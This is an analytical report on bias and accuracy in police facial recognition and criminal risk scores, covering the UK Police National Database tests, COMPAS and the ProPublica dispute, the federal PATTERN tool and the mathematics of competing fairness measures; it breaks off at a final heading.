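British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office procured the algorithm from the company Cognitec and upgraded the system in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups.

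In winter 2023 the government commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and mixed their reference pictures into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody images, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose reference picture it had left out.

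With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. At that setting, though, every search for someone outside the gallery returns a list of wrong people. Performance with a threshold was as follows.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
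| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black person outside the gallery was more than 100 times as likely to return a wrong face as a search for a White person. That ratio is imprecise because the White rate was so low that its standard error was as large as the rate itself, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. At 0.7, the ratio fell to about four, but the gap between the two rates widened from 5 percentage points to 39.

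Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but caused more missed matches, which were also unevenly distributed. The software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 91.3% of White volunteers, 86.9% of Black volunteers, and 83.0% of Black men. A threshold of 0.85 looks like the better compromise in the laboratory. Compared with 0.8, it lost fewer than two correct matches in a hundred and cut false positives by more than 90%.

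The harm from a false positive falls on someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect because a stranger resembles them. NPL estimated the race and gender of the people who would be wrongly matched, assuming the probes had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first, compared with 1% of those arrested. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of those arrested, and White men 29%, compared with 69%. NPL observed that the mix of people in the probes can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. An algorithm with equal error rates across groups would still put more innocent people from one group at risk if police searched for that group more often.

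Police search a gallery about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. By the formula above, an error rate of 2.7% on 180,000 pictures would become about 94% on 19 million. That is surely too high, because false matches cluster on certain faces and the real gallery has a different mix of people, but the laboratory rates don't predict the rate in service. The probes also differ. NPL's volunteers mostly faced the camera, in focus, and photographers retook many of the blurred shots, while police often have a frame from a security camera or a doorbell. Police Scotland found a potential match in 2% of its searches, according to the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software*. Many of those searches may have been for people with no custody photograph, so 2% is not a recall rate, but it is far below the 99.91% a force might have expected.

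### The threshold that police raised and lowered

NPL's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. According to council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in the documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

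In this case a metric does seem to have caused a deployment decision. The documents that link the reversal to the fall in possible matches are internal papers, not a public defence written afterwards. But the share of searches counted as productive was a poor measure of what the police had lost. A search counts as productive if it returns anyone, so the share rises when the software returns more false matches, and it would reach 100% if there were no threshold.

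NPL's results allow an estimate of how many of the lost "possible matches" were correct. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting kept 92% of correct matches. If that had held in police use, the 14% of searches that still returned someone at the higher threshold would have included nearly all the correct matches, and at most about 15 in every 100 searches could ever have found the right person. At the lower threshold, 56 in every 100 searches returned someone, so around 41 of those 56, or nearly three-quarters, would have returned only wrong people.

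Another reading, more favourable to the forces, is that poor probe images may score low even against the right person's custody photograph. If so, the higher threshold discarded many correct matches along with the false ones. Police could have tested this by following up a sample of the matches that disappeared. Wilding and Boffey report no count of correct matches at either setting, only complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

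In spring 2025, the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" face recognition and to search the database before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. Police had run more than 250,000 such searches in 2024.

### Publication and the official defence

The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Its summary said that, at the setting police used, the algorithm would find a person who was in the gallery in "over 99% of searches". The summary gave no figures for the bias, saying only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to return wrong people from some groups.

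The 99% figure is recall, measured on good photographs, and does not show how often people are wrongly matched. It does give a clue to the threshold, which the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose. In NPL's test, recall exceeded 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where false positive rates were at least 2.7% overall and 5.5% for Black people. The setting that produced the 99% figure therefore also produced the bias, but the summary gave no number for the bias.

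The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The people who commission a laboratory test can learn of a failure while everyone else still relies on earlier assurances.

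The Home Office responded to the findings by buying a new algorithm, due for operational testing in early 2026, which it said "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This assurance is weaker than it appears, because NPL had found no significant variation in the old algorithm's false positives at 0.85 or 0.9 either, and at 0.85 it attributed this to differences too small to assess. The assurance's value depends on whether police will use those settings, and how many correct matches the algorithm will still return on real images when they do. A Home Office spokesperson later told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning settings.

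The main defence, though, was that people, not software, make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks the result, and both must look for other evidence before acting. According to NPCC documents, forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. If the review works, a high false positive rate takes up some police time but does the public little harm.

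NPL did not test the human review, and neither had NIST, which noted evidence that people vary widely at matching faces and are often poor at it. The task is also hard because the software picks the closest faces out of millions, so the wrong candidates a reviewer sees are those who look most like the suspect. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a human check is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult.

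By March 2026, face recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. In both cases, weak or contradictory evidence should have stopped the officers. The American forces had different rules and software from British ones, so these cases do not prove that British safeguards fail, but they do show that officers may follow a wrong match even when the final decision is theirs.

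In November 2026, the inspectorate reported more direct evidence of how police in England and Wales used these searches of existing images, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR). The Home Office had asked for the inspection after NPL's findings. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some had not made enough other enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, and reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

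The defence therefore described the rules correctly but not always the practice. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence because, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police did not always log their searches. Without a record, someone police question or arrest may never learn that a face match was the reason. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so the people in them could still be falsely matched.

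CaraComp reports that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% that police wanted in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same searches, and a high share still does not show how many of the possible matches were correct.

The government announced its plans to legislate a week before the inspectors reported, so the plans were not a reaction to their findings. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute giving police specific powers and duties, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposal. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would judge whether each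 application works, whether the new body would have enough money and how technical standards would emerge. The Cognitec algorithm would have met a standard that required only high recall.

### Live scanning and the choice of denominator

Live face recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Police can calculate its false alert rate by dividing the number of false alerts by either the number of faces scanned or the total number of alerts, and the two rates can differ greatly.

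Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials and published their findings in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could analyse, officers verified 8 as correct, or 19%. The force preferred to divide errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

Both figures can be right, because the force's is roughly a false positive rate and the researchers' is a precision.

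The 19% counts only matches verified as correct, and some of the unverified matches may also have been correct. Operators dismissed 16 of the 42 matches as not credible, and officers lost another 4 people in the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 people and found that 14 were the wrong person. The other 8 matches were correct, which is 36% of the people stopped. That is still poor, but the evidence did not support newspaper reports that 81% of matches were wrong.

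The force's results have since improved greatly, whether errors are counted per face scanned, as the force does, or per alert, as the researchers did. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 2,067 as true. The force again gave prominence to the error rate per face, 0.0003%. The error rate per alert was 0.5%, or about one in 200.

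Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a gap, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if two in five of the faces scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black in only about one in 80 years with ten false alerts. The algorithm may not be the cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it also gives the software more chances to wrongly match a Black passer-by. An overall rate of false alerts per face scanned does not show this pattern.

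In 2022, two years after the Court of Appeal's *Bridges* judgment on live scanning in South Wales, NPL had tested the Metropolitan Police's live software, made by NEC, with the same volunteers. It found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but more false positives for Black people at lower thresholds. Essex Police paused its live scanning after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

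In Australia, too, a campaign group, Civil Liberties Australia, disputes the denominator police used to calculate their error rate. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces scanned, or about one for every 14 arrests.

Neither denominator accounts for wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert. Police can't count these people on a street, because they don't know who was there. Estimating the number requires a test with volunteers. In NPL's test of the NEC software at a threshold of 0.6, the system missed about one in nine of the volunteers on the watchlist.

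## Court and arrest records: the COMPAS recidivism score

Evaluators test a forecast of crime by waiting two or three years and then looking up who has been arrested. In 2016, ProPublica did this for more than 10,000 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS. The tool ranked defendants by risk about equally well among Black and White defendants, but the kinds of mistakes it made differed greatly between the two groups.

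### From questionnaire to score

COMPAS has 137 questions, which staff answer from official records and an interview with the defendant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant's parents have ever been sent to jail or prison. Most questions have no effect on the risk scores. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe), the great majority measure "needs", such as unstable housing, that a probation officer might help with. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists 25 items used in the general recidivism score and 28 in the violence score.

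The software combines these items in a linear equation to get a raw score, then converts that score to a decile of the norm group. In Northpointe's national norm group of 7,381 offenders, a raw score above −0.4 counts as medium risk for general recidivism and one above 0.2 counts as high. Because the risk levels are set by decile, about 60% of that group rates medium or high regardless of how many reoffend.

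The agency chooses which of eight norm groups to use, and a different choice can move a defendant from low to medium risk even if their answers stay the same. Wisconsin at first used Northpointe's national group. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft from the state's records, compares that group with about 21,000 of Wisconsin's own assessments from 2012 and 2013 to pick a better norm group. Defendants cannot check the equation because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

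### What Northpointe offered as proof

Northpointe's guide for practitioners has a table of AUCs from seven studies in Michigan, New York and California, most of them by Northpointe's own researchers. The AUCs range from 0.65 to 0.74. The table does not include false positive rates.

Northpointe had also begun to describe these AUCs more generously. In an earlier validation study, which ProPublica quotes, the company called an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70 "low to moderate" and anything above that "satisfactory". In the 2012 guide, it called 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate" and 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong".

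The guide mentions one independent study, in which Fass and colleagues (2008) concluded that the tool's accuracy varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe dismissed the study because it had outcomes for only 276 people, including just one White reoffender. That objection is sound, because one reoffender is too few to support any conclusion about White defendants. But without the study, agencies had little independent evidence on race.

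### ProPublica's count of the errors

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

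Following Northpointe's definition, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Its main count of errors covered 7,214 people and treated a score of 5 or more, meaning medium or high risk, as a flag.

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 as risky, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for White defendants was 23%. Among defendants who were rearrested, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk, so the false negative rate was higher for White defendants.

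The violence score's flags were wrong more often. Only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years, though this was higher than the 11% rate among everyone scored.

ProPublica also calculated concordance, a measure similar to AUC for data in which people are followed for different lengths of time. Concordance was 0.66 for the ten-point scores, below the 0.70 that Northpointe had called satisfactory. For the three risk bands, it was 0.625 for White defendants and 0.623 for Black defendants. A buyer who compared only the last two figures would have concluded that the tool treated both groups alike.

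### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Northpointe reanalysed the data and rejected the charge of bias. It argued mainly that ProPublica had used error rates that ignored the two groups' different base rates, a position summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. The company preferred to measure precision, or how often a flag was right. By ProPublica's own count, precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups and, if anything, slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

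Both sets of figures are correct. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can equalise precision and both error rates, so each side could find a measure that supported it. They disagreed about whom to count. Northpointe started from the people COMPAS had flagged as high risk, as a judge who sees the score would, and measured how many were rearrested. ProPublica started from the people who were not rearrested and measured how many had been flagged.

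Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by treating medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied that the disparity was worse with high scores alone, because 16% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had scored 8 or more, compared with 5% of White defendants. Counting only high scores raised the ratio between the two rates from about two to three but halved the difference, from 22 percentage points to 11, so the disparity was worse only as a ratio.

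On base rates, ProPublica pointed to a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. This is evidence that those factors don't explain the whole gap, but the regression can't identify the cause because it left out questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses.

ProPublica wrongly concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It inferred this from likelihood ratios of 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But its own table shows that 59% of higher-scoring White defendants and 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants reoffended. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending from their starting level, which was higher for Black defendants.

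The argument was almost entirely about Black and White defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test COMPAS on Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too. Even if one accepts Northpointe's measure, parity between Black and White defendants does not show that the score is fair to other groups.

### An error in the data

ProPublica published its dataset, which became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in it. ProPublica had collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had been followed for less than two years. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not been rearrested but kept them if they had. This left 998 extra recidivists in the data and raised the two-year recidivism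 rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds despite the mistake. The false positive rate depends only on people who were not rearrested, and the mistake did not affect their data. The false negative rate barely changed because the extra recidivists had scores similar to those of the others.

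However, the correction lowered precision, the measure on which Northpointe had based its defence. In the corrected data, about half of all flagged defendants were not rearrested within two years. The differences between the groups in precision and accuracy also grew slightly, which somewhat weakens the claim of parity. Northpointe had reanalysed the same files without noticing the mistake, as had two criminal justice academics and a court official who defended the tool in a separate rejoinder.

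The correction also makes COMPAS's overall accuracy look much less impressive. In the corrected data, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65.8% of people. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been correct for 63.8% of them. Among White defendants, that prediction would have been correct for about 70%, a higher accuracy than COMPAS achieved.

### Untrained people and a two-variable model

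COMPAS's accuracy of around 65% could still be useful if people predicted less accurately. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to predict rearrest from short descriptions of real Broward County defendants. Each participant judged 50 defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also built a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

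equivant objected that the researchers had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, and that they had no independent sample on which to validate their results. The first objection is right, but it doesn't rescue the tool. If two facts predict as well as a proprietary equation with 25 items, the buyer still has to ask what the other items add.

The comparison with people is less secure. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that repeating the experiment gave nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and their advantage was larger when participants were not told after each guess whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback. The two-variable model is the more damaging result for COMPAS, because an agency could use such a model for free and publish every weight.

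### Arrests, and outcomes nobody sees

Every figure in the dispute uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within two years, and that police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first and half in the second. The records will show rates of 30% and 20%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first neighbourhood 50% riskier than the second, even though people offend at the same rate in both, and an evaluator who used the same records would find no error.

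County records can also miss offenses committed elsewhere. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a pretrial version of COMPAS tested in Kent County, Michigan, where felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside the county could go undetected. ProPublica took its arrest data from Broward County court records, so it may have missed new arrests elsewhere in Florida.

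Jail leaves a different gap in the records. A defendant who stays locked up cannot be rearrested on the street, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. If a judge detains 60 of 100 high-scoring defendants and releases 40, of whom 20 are rearrested, precision among those released is 50%. Precision for all 100 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the detained defendants would have been rearrested, to 80%, if all of them would have been.

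More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. If judges detain the people who look most dangerous for reasons outside the score, the high scorers they release will be safer than those they detain, and the tool will appear to exaggerate risk. Judges may also detain people for reasons unrelated to risk, such as being unable to pay bail. ProPublica allowed for time in custody by counting only days spent free. That is a sensible correction for short stays, but it can't show whether someone who was never released would have reoffended.

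The score may affect who is detained. Barenstein cites work by Bo Cowgill, who found that the score had a noticeable effect on decisions at the boundaries between risk bands in Broward County. If so, COMPAS scores partly determined which of the tool's predictions could be checked.

### Why agencies adopted it

Senior judges and lawyers supported the use of risk assessment tools before there was evidence for COMPAS in particular. In 2007 the chief justices of the US states passed a resolution supporting sentencing based on research into what reduces reoffending. The American Bar Association urged states to adopt risk assessments, partly because low-risk offenders can become more likely to reoffend when imprisoned with high-risk ones. Without such tools, judges and corrections officers had been relying on intuition, and many studies had found statistical tools to be better.

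*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Broward County sheriff's office turned to COMPAS in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail, hoping to identify defendants who could safely be released. Thomas Blomberg and colleagues at Florida State University produced the county's own study, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, in 2010. It included results by race, but it came two years too late to affect the decision to adopt COMPAS.

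Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and by 2016 had still not finished validating it on the state's own population. Good AUCs from other states may have reassured officials, but there is no sign that lower ones would have changed their decision.

Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden reviewed COMPAS for California's corrections department in 2007 and found "no sound evidence" that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. They could not recommend using it on individuals. In 2010 the department published a study of 25,009 released prisoners that concluded COMPAS was reliable, though only the general score reached the conventional AUC threshold of 0.70, and the violence score's AUC was 0.65.

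### Warnings instead of a ban

The best-known legal challenge came from Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The presentence report warned that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecutor relied on them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

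Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he could at least check the answers about his own history and dispute the resulting score. They barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether a person could be supervised safely in the community.

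The Wisconsin Supreme Court required a written warning in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The judge must be told that Northpointe keeps the weights secret and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals. The judge must also be told that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and that Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

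The validation evidence before the court was mixed. New York had found the tool's accuracy "satisfactory". Wisconsin, which was defending the use of COMPAS, cited a primer that put its predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. If those figures are AUCs, the low end is no better than chance. The court also cited ProPublica's findings, published seven weeks earlier, and Northpointe's objection to them, but said it could not judge the science.

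*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that the required warning was unlikely to make judges properly sceptical, because it did not convey how strong the criticisms were and judges were poorly placed to evaluate such tools. The warning contains no error rates, so it does not tell judges that in Broward County nearly half of the Black defendants who were not rearrested had been flagged as higher risk.

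It is also hard to tell how much the score affected Loomis's sentence. The judge cited it as a reason at sentencing, but later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. A judge defending a decision has an incentive to say this, but Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

The company, equivant, presented the ruling as an endorsement in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". COMPAS remained in use for presentence reports elsewhere, and Michigan issued a *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) the year after the ruling. It is much harder to establish how many courts consulted COMPAS in 2025 or 2026, because the United States has no official register of risk tools. The error rates that people still quote come from defendants scored in one county in 2013 and 2014.

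### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

Congress, by contrast, required a risk tool for federal prisons in the First Step Act of 2018, and required the Department of Justice to re-validate it every year and publish the results. The tool, called PATTERN, has separate general and violent recidivism scores for men and women, and sorts prisoners into four risk levels. Prisoners in the lower two levels can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, while those in the upper two can earn only 10.

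PATTERN is better than COMPAS by the usual standard, AUC. The version that the Bureau of Prisons began using in January 2020 had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79. But two outside consultants who checked the data and code for the first annual review found that its developers had made a series of mistakes. For example, the developers had counted prisoners as completing programmes they had only joined, and had treated each day of work in prison industries as a separate completed course.

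The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. A provisional version with the new weights put about one prisoner in ten at a different risk level and moved more than 4% across the threshold for the extra credit. Yet the corrected tool's AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.79, were no better than the faulty tool's. AUC could not have revealed the mistakes because both sets of weights ranked prisoners about equally well.

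A separate problem was that prison staff worked out the scores by hand. When the bureau recalculated them by computer for everyone in custody on 28 November 2020, more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level from the one on file. An AUC calculated from clean research data does not measure how accurate the scores these prisoners received were. The bureau had also been using scoring sheets with typing errors, and it reassessed 1,745 people after finding the errors.

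The review then tested whether people with the same score but different ethnicity were equally likely to reoffend, and found statistically significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The general score overstated the risk for Black women by 6 to 7% relative to White women, and understated it for Native Americans by 12 to 15%. For Black men the overstatement was small but seemed to be growing, from nothing detectable among prisoners released in 2014 and 2015 to 3% among those released in 2017. The violence score understated the risk for Black men and women in some of the tests. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more than how many tests found one.

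Official review led to several changes. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, which removed the errors of hand calculation, but did not adopt the corrected weights until April 2022, 15 months after the first review had made the mistakes public. The attorney general also moved the boundaries between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. The general score still overstated the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners. The reviewers acknowledged that the corrected version of the tool had "neither exacerbated nor solved" the problem.

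PATTERN counts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years as general recidivism, so some of the difference may come from that definition. In September 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction to replace it. The new measure would leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it would still depend on whom police arrest and which cases prosecutors pursue. As of August 2024, the reviewers could not say when the new data would be ready.

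## What mathematics proves about competing error rates

Northpointe judged COMPAS by its precision, while ProPublica used its error rates. Within months of ProPublica's article, researchers had proved with a few lines of algebra that no imperfect tool could satisfy both standards as long as Black and White defendants had different rates of rearrest.

### From the table of outcomes to an equation

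Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the two sides' figures in a single equation, which follows from the table of outcomes. Take N defendants and let p be the base rate, here the share with a new arrest. Let FNR be the false negative rate and PPV the precision. The tool misses a share FNR of the pN people with a new arrest, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. A share PPV of all flags are correct and the rest are wrong, which means (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing the result by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR:

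FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, only the first term can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

ProPublica's counts for Broward County give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
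| p/(1 − p), the odds of rearrest | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV, wrong flags per correct flag | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR, recall | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product of the last three rows: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The products match the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, as they must, because the equation holds for any table of outcomes. The separate terms help to explain the gap. The odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, so if precision and recall had been equal across the groups, their false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

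Barenstein's correction to the data does not remove the conflict, because the corrected base rates still differ.

Chouldechova then considered how a designer could respond. One option is to keep precision at 59% for both groups and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate. That would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. Another option is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If COMPAS had made errors about Black defendants at the White rates, its flags would have been right 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

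### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no flag at one threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, among people with a score of 0.3, 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
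- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof works by adding up the scores. If scores are calibrated, their total in each group equals the number of people who turn out positive. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 are positive, so the scores total 50. If the 50 negatives average 0.3, their scores total 15, which leaves 35 for the positives, an average of 0.7. Suppose that a second group of 100 has only 20 positives, so its scores total 20. Its 80 negatives cannot also average 0.3, because their scores alone would then total 24.

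Lower averages don't help, because each 0.1 added to the negatives' average takes 0.1 from the positives' average in the first group but 0.4 in the second. The groups can match on both averages only if prediction is perfect, with every negative scoring 0 and every positive scoring 1. If the base rates are equal, the trade-off is the same in both groups and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, though it would be useless for deciding whom to release.

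Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

### Choosing the measure

A vendor whose tool has similar precision across groups can truthfully advertise that and omit the error rates, while a vendor whose tool has equal error rates can advertise those and omit the precision. The choice of measure therefore partly determines whether a tool is judged fair. Northpointe cited equal precision to defend COMPAS in 2016, eight years after Broward County adopted the tool, so that defense cannot have caused the county's decision.

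An agency can keep the choice of measure for itself by naming one before it sees any results. It can also ask for the four counts in the table of outcomes, for each group and each threshold it might use, and calculate every measure from those. But critics can choose among measures as freely as vendors can. When base rates differ, critics of any imperfect tool can find a measure it fails, so one failed measure is weak evidence that the tool is badly made.

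The theorem requires some imbalance but does not fix its size, so part of a disparity may be avoidable. Better prediction can reduce the imbalance, as it did for Microsoft's gender classifier.

COMPAS also had an avoidable disparity between men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that fewer than half of the Broward County women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. COMPAS therefore failed the kind of test for sex that Northpointe said it passed for race. According to ProPublica, Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

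### The argument against equal false positive rates

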